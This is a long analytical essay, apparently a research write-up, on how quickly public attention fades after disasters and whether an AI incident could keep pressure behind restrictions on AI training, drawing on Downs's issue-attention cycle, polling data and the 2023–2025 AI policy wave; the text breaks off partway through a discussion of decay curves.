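# How Long Public Attention Lasts After a Disaster, and Whether It Could Sustain Restrictions on AI Development

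## The question and the terms it needs

Public attention to a problem tends to rise quickly after a disaster and then fall, often before the problem is solved. Political scientists have studied this pattern since the early 1970s, mostly in the United States and using cases such as pollution, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear power. They have tried to explain why some disasters lead to new laws while others of similar size change little, and why policy that has been stable for a long time sometimes changes abruptly.

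The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence. People who write about AI risk often speak of a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that makes people take larger dangers seriously, and some of them expect such an incident to create the political will to slow AI down. Whether it would depends partly on how long public pressure lasts after an incident like those that alarmed the public in 2026. That pressure may sustain some kinds of restriction much longer than others. A restriction on development is any rule or commitment that stops or limits training, the long computation that produces a new AI model. A company that pauses its own training for a month has adopted one, and so has a legislature that bans training above a certain scale.

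### Salience and opinion

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, regardless of which side they take. People can favor one side for years without thinking about the issue much, and American attitudes to AI are a clear example.

Polls since at least 2023 have found that most Americans want AI development slowed or think it is moving too fast. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development while 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center (2026), run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% thought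 AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

Polls taken between those dates had similar results. In May 2025, only 23% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI quickly even if that led to mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). That December, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and in February 2026 majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In May 2026, 71% thought AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently and sampled different groups, so the gap between 72% and 64% is not evidence that opinion has softened. It is safer to conclude that a large and fairly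 steady majority favours caution.

Salience is much lower. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, and people may name more than one problem. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July 2026, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Less than 0.5%, or fewer than six people, gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology". In Gallup's running table, *Most Important Problem*, the category was also below 0.5% in May and June, and it was at 1% in August and September. In the month when nearly two-thirds of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, about 1% named technology unprompted as a leading national problem.

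The Gallup question responds to events. "War in the Middle East" rose from under 0.5% of answers in February 2026 to 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July. Some people who fear AI may have answered in terms of jobs, and Gallup would presumably have counted them under unemployment, but that category stood at 1% in July, so adding all of it would barely change the result. A better objection to using the question to measure worry about AI is that it sets a very high bar. Someone can care a good deal about AI and still name inflation, and an issue that ranks fifth for everyone would hardly appear in the table.

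Polls get far higher figures when the pollster names the issue. In May 2026, nearly 8 in 10 registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to Balara's Fox News report *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In an exit poll at the November midterm elections, over half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But when the same poll asked voters to pick the most important issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

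Blue Rose Research, the pollster David Shor's firm, found that AI was a bigger election issue for voters than guns, climate change or abortion, as Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported. This is compatible with Gallup's results, because guns drew under 0.5% in Gallup's July table, and abortion and the environment drew 1% each. An issue could overtake all of them and still be small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but that is weak evidence of how often they think about it.

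The distinction matters because elected officials can go against majority opinion for a long time if that majority votes on other issues. The 2023 Vox article expressed hope that the 72% figure would embolden policymakers. Three years later, the Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump was still resisting a slowdown, arguing that it would benefit China, although 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. In a discussion published by The Argument, one participant asked what would make the issue more salient and worried that the answer was a crisis. Another recalled that polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it.

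If that is right, an incident would mainly raise the salience of AI, because a majority already favours caution. An alarmed public would be one in which that majority thought about AI often enough to punish a politician over it. The quantity to forecast is therefore how long salience stays high. Polls that still find 65% or 70% in favour of a slowdown a year after an incident would not show that any pressure on politicians remained.

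### The levels of the agenda

An agenda is the set of problems that the public, the press or a government is attending to at a given time. The idea that issues compete for a place on it goes back at least to Cobb and Elder's *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (1971), and later writers have divided the agenda into levels. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, lists four: the agenda universe (every idea that anyone might raise), the systemic agenda (what society thinks deserves attention), the institutional agenda (what a government body is considering) and the decision agenda (what that body is about to act on).

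For forecasting it helps to split the systemic agenda into the public's and the media's, since one can measure them separately, and to drop the agenda universe, which contains nearly everything. That leaves four levels:

- the public agenda, the problems that ordinary people have on their minds;
- the media agenda, the problems that news organisations are covering;
- the governmental agenda, the problems that officials and legislators are working on;
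- the decision agenda, the short list of proposals actually up for a vote or an order.

Issues do not move automatically from one level to the next. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of "Medicare for All", a proposal for government-run health insurance. Americans argue about it constantly, so it stays on the systemic agenda. The institutional agenda is narrower. On a strict reading, an issue reaches it only when a legislator has put it into a bill and the bill has gone to a committee.

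Several things can stop an issue on the way. A legislature can hold only so many hearings and votes in a session. Opponents can also block an issue. Birkland points out that political actors aim to take issues off the agenda as much as to put them on it, and that the ability to do so is an important part of power. It may also be unclear which institution should handle an issue. When Fox News polled voters on who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A member of Congress who wanted to act on the majority's preference for caution would therefore lack majority support for Congress as the overseer.

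One part of a broad worry may also gain political attention while the rest does not. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio in November 2026, made data centres a central part of his campaign, according to CBS News, and most voters opposed having one built in their community. Data centres are an AI issue on the public agenda and in electoral politics, but a separate one from whether companies should stop training more capable models. Public pressure over electricity and land could stay high for years without any legislature considering a halt on training.

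Officials may also take up an issue without broad public pressure. Birkland calls natural disasters a "policy without publics", an area in which technical experts press for action while most citizens take no part. Seismologists, engineers and a few well-placed advocates kept earthquakes on the American governmental agenda during the 1970s, until Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. Officials' attention can thus outlast the public's by years if someone keeps pressing for action.

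Researchers have not always distinguished between the levels of attention. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) compared research on agenda setting in media studies and policy studies. Among the main differences it identified was that media studies examined the public agenda, while policy studies examined the policymaking agenda. A forecaster who uses a finding about how quickly news coverage fades to predict how long a committee will stay interested is likely to be wrong by a wide margin.

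### Lapsing and standing restrictions

How much fading attention matters depends on what happens to a restriction if nobody acts. A lapsing restriction, such as a one-year moratorium, ends unless someone renews it. A standing restriction, such as a statute with no expiry date, stays in force unless someone repeals it.

Supporters of a restriction that expires unless renewed have to win each renewal with whatever public attention remains. Suppose, for illustration, that attention above its normal level halves every three months after an incident. A one-year moratorium then first comes up for renewal after four halvings, when a sixteenth of the extra attention remains. By the second renewal, only 1/256 remains, which is practically nothing. Unless another incident has occurred, supporters will need other grounds for renewal, such as the restriction's good record or the backing of firms that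 have already adapted to it.

Once a standing restriction is in place, its opponents must get repeal onto the governmental agenda and then onto the decision agenda, against every other claim on legislators' time. The limited agenda space that makes a restriction hard to pass therefore helps to protect it afterwards. To illustrate with invented odds, if supporters have an 80% chance of winning each annual renewal, a lapsing restriction has about a 33% chance of surviving five renewals (0.8⁵). If opponents have a 5% chance of winning repeal in any given year, a standing restriction has about a 77% chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵). These calculations treat each contest as independent, but real contests are not, since a rule that has survived twice may become routine, or its opponents may become better organised.

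How long public pressure must last therefore depends on the type of restriction. Pressure for a standing restriction must last until the measure passes, and its decline after that does limited harm. If the restriction lapses, pressure or some substitute for it is needed at each renewal date. Supporters may still have to settle for a restriction that lapses, because hesitant legislators will sometimes vote for a temporary measure when they would refuse a permanent one.

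Voluntary pauses fit the scheme awkwardly. A company that stops training "until further notice" has adopted a standing restriction, since the pause lasts until someone ends it. But a standing restriction is protected by the number of people who must agree to repeal it, and a few executives can end a company's pause in an afternoon.

### Three theories and six steps

Forecasters have mostly three theories to work with. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem passes through five stages, rising suddenly and then fading, usually while the problem remains unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle, and alarm about an AI incident would ordinarily follow it if nothing renewed the alarm.

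Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such an event can mobilise groups to fix the failures it exposes, but not every disaster does so.

*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) summarises the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed in 1993. They argued that policy stays nearly fixed for long periods because a "policy monopoly" controls how an issue is defined and who has access to the institutions that decide it. In their theory, policy changes a great deal at once when rising attention upsets the "policy image", the common understanding of what an issue is about, and new actors gain access to the places where officials make decisions.

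From these a forecaster can build an estimate in six steps.

1. Place the issue in its cycle. This comes first because a rate of decline means little for an issue on which alarm is still growing.
2. Measure the decay. Count attention at regular intervals, subtract its normal level, and work out its half-life, the time in which the remainder falls by half.
3. Classify the event. Decide whether the incident qualifies as a focusing event or whether it has mainly alarmed specialists.
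4. See who is ready. A policy window, the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, may close before a group that starts from nothing has drafted a bill.
5. Allow for thresholds. Months of pressure may produce no change at all and a little more may produce a great deal, so a forecast that moves policy in proportion to attention will usually be wrong.
6. Judge what survives. For each restriction that might pass, establish whether it lapses or stands, who could end it, and who would still defend it once attention had returned to normal.

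## Placing an issue in Downs's issue-attention cycle

If news coverage halves two months after an incident, the public may have lost interest, or people may still be angry while reporters wait for the next development. To tell which, a forecaster has to know where the issue stands in its cycle. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) asked how long the public would stay focused on a problem, and whether that was long enough to create pressure for policy change. His example was American concern about the environment, which had grown much faster than the environment had changed. He concluded that alarm about most domestic problems follows real conditions only loosely. It rises and fades through five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

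### The five stages and what moves an issue along

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public takes little notice. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this point than when the public became interested, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. A dramatic series of events often ends the stage, as the riots in American cities did between 1965 and 1967. Downs added that an issue could also gain public attention "for other reasons", which he did not explain.

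In the next stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", people become frightened of the problem and confident that society can fix it fairly soon. Downs traced this confidence to American political culture, in which voters press leaders to claim that every problem has a solution. Alarm without confidence might lead only to resignation, but people who feel both demand action, which gives politicians a reason to promise it.

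People then start to notice that a real solution would take a great deal of money and require large groups to give something up, because the arrangements behind the problem benefit people, often millions of them. Cars cause smog and congestion, but they also let people travel when and where they like. Sometimes a technical fix removes part of the harm and requires only money. Downs thought Americans began by assuming that nearly every problem had such a fix, but he believed that most pressing social problems did not, since they usually involved one group exploiting another or keeping it from something valuable.

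Interest then declines, so gradually that Downs called the change almost imperceptible. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and some get bored. Most feel a mixture of these. By then another issue has usually reached the alarmed discovery stage, and its novelty draws people away.

The press plays a large part in this. Downs argued that people consume news largely as entertainment, so a problem has to stay dramatic to compete with other stories. Once television stopped showing riots every night, interest in the problems behind them fell sharply. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows described reporters repeatedly picking up and dropping her subject. By her account, they discover something "new", coax dramatic statements out of extremists, then find a few doubters and write about disarray. They then ignore the topic until they can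 present it as new again.

Downs gave two explanations for the decline and did not say how much each contributed. People may turn away because they have realized how much they would have to give up to solve the problem, or because the story has stopped being interesting. If the sacrifice matters most, an AI restriction that requires little of ordinary people could keep its support long after the headlines stop, and its opponents would do best to publicize what people would have to give up. If boredom matters most, the size of the sacrifice is almost irrelevant and only new events will keep the public engaged.

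The last stage, post-problem, is a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals of interest. It differs from the pre-problem stage because the earlier interest has usually left behind agencies, programmes or laws, which Downs said almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty and still running in 1972. Congress replaced it three years later and the successor closed in 1981, so even his own example did not last, although several of the office's programmes outlived it. He also expected an issue that had been through the cycle to receive more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

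Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs never made clear whether the public realises the cost before or after government acts. Often the cost becomes apparent only when officials try to carry out a law. The order matters for AI restrictions. If a legislature limits AI training during the months of alarm, people will learn what the limit costs when a rule already exists and someone has the job of enforcing it. If the legislature waits, the argument about costs may defeat the bill.

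With AI, Downs's cycle can also be confused with the hype cycle, the consultancy Gartner's account of how expectations of a new technology rise and fall. Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) likens the two, and AI is going through both at once. Downs described enthusiasm for solving a problem, whereas enthusiasm for chatbots is for a product. A disappointing new model may reduce enthusiasm for chatbots without making anyone less worried about AI.

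### Which problems go through the cycle, and whether AI is one

Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do, he wrote, generally have three characteristics to some degree:

- most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does;
- the arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority;
- the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or no longer has them.

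Downs had in mind problems such as crime, drug addiction and unemployment, each of which affected millions of Americans but usually less than 15% of the population. Once the news moves on, everyone else has little in daily life to remind them of the problem. Economic conditions, by contrast, have remained a concern in Gallup's polling while most other issues have come and gone, according to Thingfinder.

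AI raises several problems, some of which resemble the economy more than others do. Fear of losing a job affects anyone whose work consists of tasks that models do well. Data centres affect the people who live near them and, if electricity prices rise, a whole region. People with higher power bills will be reminded of the subject even without news coverage. These problems fit poorly with Downs's condition that most people escape the harm, so attention to jobs and data centres should fade more slowly than his cycle implies.

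But Downs's test concerned how many people suffer from a problem, and far more people worry that AI will take their job than have lost one to it. Few people mentioned unemployment in Gallup's July 2026 poll, which suggests that losing a job to AI is not yet a common experience. The danger from training more capable models is even more remote. A catastrophe could harm everybody, but until one happens, most people have no experience of it. A threat to everyone that has so far injured few people holds public attention much as harm to a small minority does.

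AI clearly meets the condition about benefits. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and a few companies and their investors have enormous sums at stake. But a restriction on development would leave existing products in place. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters would lose only future improvements, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a car. The visible losses would fall on developers, investors and chip makers. The rest of the public would miss out on growth or medical advances, and people rarely notice losses of that sort. Realising the cost may therefore affect the public less than it did in Downs's examples. The companies have a strong incentive to publicise losses that voters would otherwise miss. Arguing that a slowdown would help China is an effective way to do this, because it presents a loss to a few firms as a loss to the country.

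Downs's criterion of excitement is harder to apply to AI. New models arrive every few months, so AI is often in the news, but much of the coverage is about what the systems can do. The harm they cause often lacks pictures. Television can show a riot night after night, but an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers leaves log files for specialists to read. Even a serious incident could lose its drama quickly if nobody was hurt and the technical explanation took weeks.

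Downs asked only that a problem have these characteristics "to some degree", so counting them won't show whether an issue will go through the cycle. They still separate the parts of the AI issue fairly well. Worry about jobs and data centres has some protection against fading, since many people encounter the cause in their own lives. Worry about training more dangerous models has very little, unless dramatic incidents keep happening. This is a problem for supporters of a halt, because their proposal addresses the worry about training, which is more likely to fade. Downs did allow that aspects of a faded problem can become attached to another that later dominates, so concern about training could survive that way.

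### What Downs forecast for the environment, and what happened

Downs recognised that the environment did not fit his conditions neatly either. In 1972 he judged that the issue had already passed through alarmed discovery, was well into the stage of realising costs and was beginning to decline. He still expected it to hold public attention longer than most issues. Pollution was visible and threatened nearly everyone, and the public could blame a small number of rich and powerful polluters. Technical fixes existed for much of it. Companies could pass the cost on through prices, so politicians could demand cleaner air without raising taxes, and an industry selling pollution controls would have an interest in continued spending. The word "environment" was also vague enough to cover many causes. But Downs warned, in a passage quoted in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*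 (Hulme, 2022), that nobody should underestimate how easily the public grows bored with something that poses no immediate threat to it.

Downs was right that the decline would be slow. In October 1972, a few months after his article appeared, Congress passed the Clean Water Act over President Nixon's veto, and the Endangered Species Act followed in 1973. Meadows estimated that the excitement after the first Earth Day, in April 1970, lasted almost a decade. By the early 1980s, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Ecological Economics*, Americans worried more about unemployment and recession and feared that environmental rules would slow the economy. Concern about cost and competition from another issue both seem to have contributed to the decline, while boredom is harder to detect. A forecaster who took "beginning to decline" in 1972 to mean that the chance for new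 laws had passed would have failed to predict some of the most important environmental statutes in American history.

Public attention then returned to the environment. In December 1988 Meadows (1988) reported that garbage barges and the greenhouse effect were on front pages again and that college enrolments in environmental science had tripled that year. She had mixed feelings because she still bore scars from what she called the last ecological fad. Few voters made the environment their top issue. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, 4% called it the most important issue in their choice at the 1984 election, 10% in 1988 and 5% in 1992.

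Hulme, a Cambridge geographer, identifies four later waves of attention to climate change in Western media, in 1989–91, 2006–09, 2015–16 and 2019–21. The last three all came around a major United Nations climate conference, so a scheduled diplomatic event can apparently help draw attention to an issue without a disaster. In June 2022 he suspected that the latest wave was ending, partly because Sky News had moved a daily climate programme from prime time to mid-afternoon after a year, but he expected further waves.

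The beginning of the cycle is as hard to date as the end. *Pollution, Political Agendas, and Policy Windows* (1996) places the emergence of pollution as a significant national issue in the late 1950s, many years earlier than historians usually do and before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962). On that account, national concern preceded the burst of alarm that Downs described by at least a decade, and the pre-problem stage was less quiet than his scheme implies. Schoenfeld, Meier and Griffin (1979), in *Constructing a Social Problem*, found that the American daily press was fairly slow to treat the environment as a single subject, which suggests that newspapers did not start the alarm. They also found that even in the late 1970s its reporting only partly reflected the ideas of environmental advocates.

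Downs was also broadly right that institutions would outlast the excitement. Power Line, a conservative blog that credits him with foreseeing environmentalism's decline, still expected the Environmental Protection Agency and environmental law to affect the economy for a long time. The blog was complaining about this, which makes the concession more believable. The weakest part of his forecast was the single rise and long fall, because attention to the environment rose and fell several times over fifty years. If AI reaches the post-problem stage, it may likewise be between waves of attention.

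### Tests on other issues

Because the cycle's five stages can be of any length, it can be made to fit many issues after the fact, so applying it is most useful when the result could have proved wrong. Petersen (2010), in *Revisiting Downs' Issue-Attention Cycle*, extended the cycle from domestic problems to international terrorism. She argued that it explained why policymakers look for simple solutions, why the public supports them, and why the press fails to cover intractable problems meaningfully. It is hard to see what evidence would count against this argument. The link between alarm and simple solutions may still be useful to forecasters, because a halt on training is among the simplest AI policies. But a public that wants quick action might be just as satisfied with a summit declaration.

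In *Up and Down with COVID-19*, published by Pundit in late 2020, the political scientists Sonia Mazey and Jeremy Richardson took a bigger risk by applying the cycle to an issue that was still developing. The early stages fitted well. Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, one of them "preaching to empty halls", and New Zealand's lockdown then met almost no dissent. As the economic cost became clear, businesses joined the argument and the government began to talk about balance. Mazey and Richardson saw signs that New Zealand might already have reached the post-problem stage, with new bodies managing the virus out of the public eye.

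In August 2021 the New Zealand government put the whole country back into lockdown, and early in 2022 protesters against its vaccine rules occupied the grounds of Parliament for more than three weeks. The paper had described the stages accurately but treated a pause as the later part of the cycle, as Downs arguably had with the environment. In both cases the underlying problem was still changing, as AI is now. Downs's scheme has no place for such change, since he treated attention as largely independent of conditions.

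*Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) is the most careful of these tests. It analyses coverage of plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. Its central case is StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only as animal feed, which campaigners deliberately turned into a scandal. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink had reached human food. He had taco shells tested, and when the laboratory found StarLink in them, he searched a newspaper database for a reporter likely to take the story.

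The *Post* ran the story on its second page on 18 September. Four days later Kraft recalled the shells nationwide, and other companies later recalled millions of boxes of similar products. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, dismissed senior managers of its crop division and put the division up for sale. In December reporters revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known since 1997 that the maize had contaminated human food. This might have led to congressional hearings, but editors gave the story mostly to business and science reporters. It also competed with a presidential election and the disputed vote count in Florida. Coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record, yet polls found little or no effect on public attention, and regulators made incremental changes at most.

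Coverage of an issue can therefore reach a record and still be small compared with coverage of other issues. Plotted alone, the coverage of biotechnology looks like a textbook case of alarmed discovery, but the comparison shows that the public had hardly noticed. Nisbet and Huge attribute the difference in coverage partly to where officials handle an issue. Regulatory agencies admit few participants and prefer technical arguments, which gives political reporters little to cover. Congress and the White House admit many more participants, and conflict there attracts attention. Politicians often reach a temporary solution and hand the details back to an agency, which makes the issue less dramatic again.

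Nisbet and Huge also collected the standard criticisms of Downs, which are that he did not explain what drives the cycle and neglected both how people define an issue and how other issues compete with it. The last criticism is a little unfair, because he did say that a newer issue helps to push out an older one and that parts of an old problem can attach themselves to a new one. But he gave each idea only a sentence or two, and they imply opposite effects, since related issues can crowd each other out or attention to one can spill over to the next. DeGolia (2014), in *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium*, studied both effects between energy and environmental policy in the United States, and doubted that anyone could reliably predict which policies Congress would take up and when. Downs's scheme gives no way to tell whether an argument about AI's electricity use would bring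 more scrutiny to the companies that train models or use up the hearings that would have dealt with training.

### The AI wave of 2023–2025

Between late 2022 and early 2025, public attention to AI went through nearly the whole cycle without a disaster to start it. In the pre-problem stage, which lasted until November 2022, researchers wrote about dangerous AI for years and a few organisations worked on little else, while most people came across the subject in films. Downs's view that conditions are usually worst before the public notices fits AI badly, because AI systems became much more capable, and more able to cause harm, after 2022.

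OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, call the launch a focusing event, though it did not cause the sudden harm that the term usually implies. They argue that it drew far more discussion than OpenAI's earlier image generator because more jobs depend on writing than on making pictures, because machine-written text is harder than machine-made images to tell from human work, and because Microsoft put the technology into widely used products. Anyone could also try it for free. People discovering the problem by using the product may be an example of the "other reasons" that Downs mentions but does not explain.

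Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its launch and 1 February 2023. People in technical work such as programming and mathematics joined the discussion earlier and were more favourable. People whose jobs centred on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The overall mood became more critical over the weeks, mostly because new and more sceptical people arrived, and the early enthusiasts largely kept their views. A more critical average therefore need not mean that an enthusiastic public has reached Downs's stage of realising the cost, since the average can shift without anyone changing their mind. The data cover two months on one platform and stop before the political argument began, so they cannot show what happened to opinion later.

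Alarmed discovery, in the political sense, lasted from March to about November 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no major laboratory announced that it would comply. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two weeks later he joined hundreds of researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.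 On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks.

Ministers and executives also showed the confidence Downs described, speaking as though governments could get ahead of the problem within a year or two. Downs would not have expected the companies causing the alarm to help spread it and ask for regulation, which polluters in 1970 had not done. Their support may have made the early consensus look broader than it was, because a company can support regulation in principle without giving anything up until someone drafts a bill. The open letter, the best-known proposal for a halt in this period, appeared less than four months after ChatGPT, and no major laboratory paused even though attention was still high.

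After Bletchley, much of the American work passed to agencies, chiefly the Department of Commerce, which had to write standards and reporting rules. This resembles the hand-over Nisbet and Huge describe, and it probably made the issue less dramatic. The cost stage began in earnest in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several large investors and prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it, arguing that it would damage innovation in the state and burden developers who release their models openly. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 22 months after ChatGPT appeared.

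The opposition to the bill was Downs's powerful minority defending its benefits, but the public, which he expected to realise the cost, hardly took part. Large majorities favoured slower AI development in 2023 and still did in 2026, with little sign in between that voters had decided caution was too expensive. Companies, investors and officials discovered the costs instead. Newsom also gave reasons for his veto other than cost, objecting that the bill singled out models by size when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. If the cost stage is dated from the veto, that date marks a change in the governmental agenda, and the public's interest may have followed a different timetable.

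The decline ran from the autumn of 2024 to February 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and nearly 26 months after the release of ChatGPT. Around 10 February, the governments that had met at Bletchley gathered in Paris for what the French hosts named the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The revocation is weak evidence of fading attention, because the Republican platform had promised it the previous July and the election that led to it was decided mostly on other subjects. A change of government can remove a measure even when public support for it has not fallen. Downs wrote about the public's mood and left elections out of his account of decline.

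If AI reached the post-problem stage, it stayed there for part of 2025. Some institutions persisted, much as Downs predicted. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart got a new name and a narrower purpose in June. Peters and Hogwood's counts of changes to federal agencies show the same general pattern, in which government activity on an issue falls from its peak but usually stays above its earlier level. But the revivals began almost immediately. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

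## Measuring attention and how fast it fades

Downs didn't say how long his stages last, so a forecaster who decides that an issue is past its peak still doesn't know whether the pressure will last three weeks or three years. Estimating that requires a series of attention measurements, a normal level to subtract from them, and a curve that extends the series beyond the last measurement. Reasonable people can choose each of these differently, and their forecasts may then differ by years.

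### What the measures count

Gallup's "most important problem" question comes closest to measuring salience directly, but the answers can change for reasons other than a loss of interest. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003) argued that the question mixes an issue's importance with the degree to which it is a problem, meaning how far things are from what people want. In his model, people name the issue for which the product of the two is highest. He tested part of this on Gallup answers from 1973 to 2000, and found that more people named the economy when leading economic indicators worsened and more named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia rose. People can therefore stop naming an issue they care about because it is going well. If Congress passed a limit on AI training and voters felt safer, fewer of them would name AI. A forecaster might mistake their satisfaction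 for indifference, even though they could still strongly oppose repealing the limit.

The answers also depend on what else is happening. A recession would probably reduce the number of people who name AI even if nobody had changed their mind about it. Wlezien found that mentions of the economy and of foreign affairs tended to move in opposite directions between 1945 and 1972, but not afterward. AI currently has strong competition from politics and government, which about a third of Americans named as the country's top issue in a 2025 Gallup survey, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). Because Gallup publishes results for the question monthly, a ten-day burst of alarm could come and go between two polls.

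Daily counts of news stories go back decades. Researchers usually make them by searching for keywords, which can return unrelated stories. For *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg searched American television archives for foreign disasters and had to exclude "Quaker" from the search for earthquakes and "cease-fire" from the search for fires. Counting stories about AI incidents is harder, because "AI" also appears in stories about phones, share prices and films.

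News counts measure what editors choose to cover, and editors favour some kinds of harm. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that coverage rose after disasters, but went disproportionately to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, with less for floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold. Coverage in other countries was also strongly related to the number of deaths. An AI incident that exposes a serious danger but kills nobody would probably get less coverage than the danger deserves. Heavy coverage may also fail to reach the public, as the record coverage of plant biotechnology in 2000 did.

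Search and Wikipedia traffic reflect what the public does more directly, and anyone can download the data a day or so later. But news coverage drives some of this traffic. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of Wikipedia readers in which 30% had come to a page because of something in the media and 13% because of a current event. When news stories and page views rise together, forecasters therefore shouldn't count them as two independent signs of public interest. Traffic may also fall only because most curious people have already read the article and have little reason to read it again. Google Trends scores are hard to compare across charts because each is relative to the highest value in its own comparison, so a score of 50 in one chart may represent far more searches than a score of 50 in another.

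Counts of congressional hearings measure the governmental agenda. The Policy Agendas Project, which Baumgartner and Jones started, has classified American hearings by subject back to 1946. A hearing takes up committee time that could have gone to another subject, so it is better evidence of official interest than a speech. But committee chairs decide what to hold hearings on, and a change of majority can abruptly end a series of them. Counts also don't distinguish hearings on the dangers of AI from hearings on how to beat China in developing it.

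After a sudden event, the measures usually move in a predictable order. News coverage starts within hours. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, found that 73% of Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes reached their peak views less than five days after they were created. Any change in the Gallup answers appears in the next monthly poll or the one after. Hearings can take much longer. Sam Altman first testified to the Senate more than five months after the release of ChatGPT.

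Officials sometimes draw attention to an issue before the news media do. Eisensee and Strömberg point to an earlier study by Jonathan Mermin, who found that influential politicians had spoken about Somalia before television decided to cover it, although commentators often cite the American intervention there in 1992 as a case of television forcing a government to act. If hearings on AI increase before news coverage does, officials may be creating the attention they later describe as public demand.

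### Three shapes of decay

The simplest assumption is that attention loses the same proportion in every period. In symbols,

A(t) = A₀ × e^(−βt)

where A(t) is attention above its normal level at time t after the peak, A₀ is the height of the peak, and β is the rate of loss. The half-life is about 0.69 ÷ β, and it is the same whenever one measures it. This is the curve to expect if each person loses interest independently of everyone else. It has almost no tail. After ten half-lives less than a thousandth of the extra attention is left.

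Under a power law, attention falls by the same proportion each time the elapsed time doubles:

A(t) = C × t^(−α)

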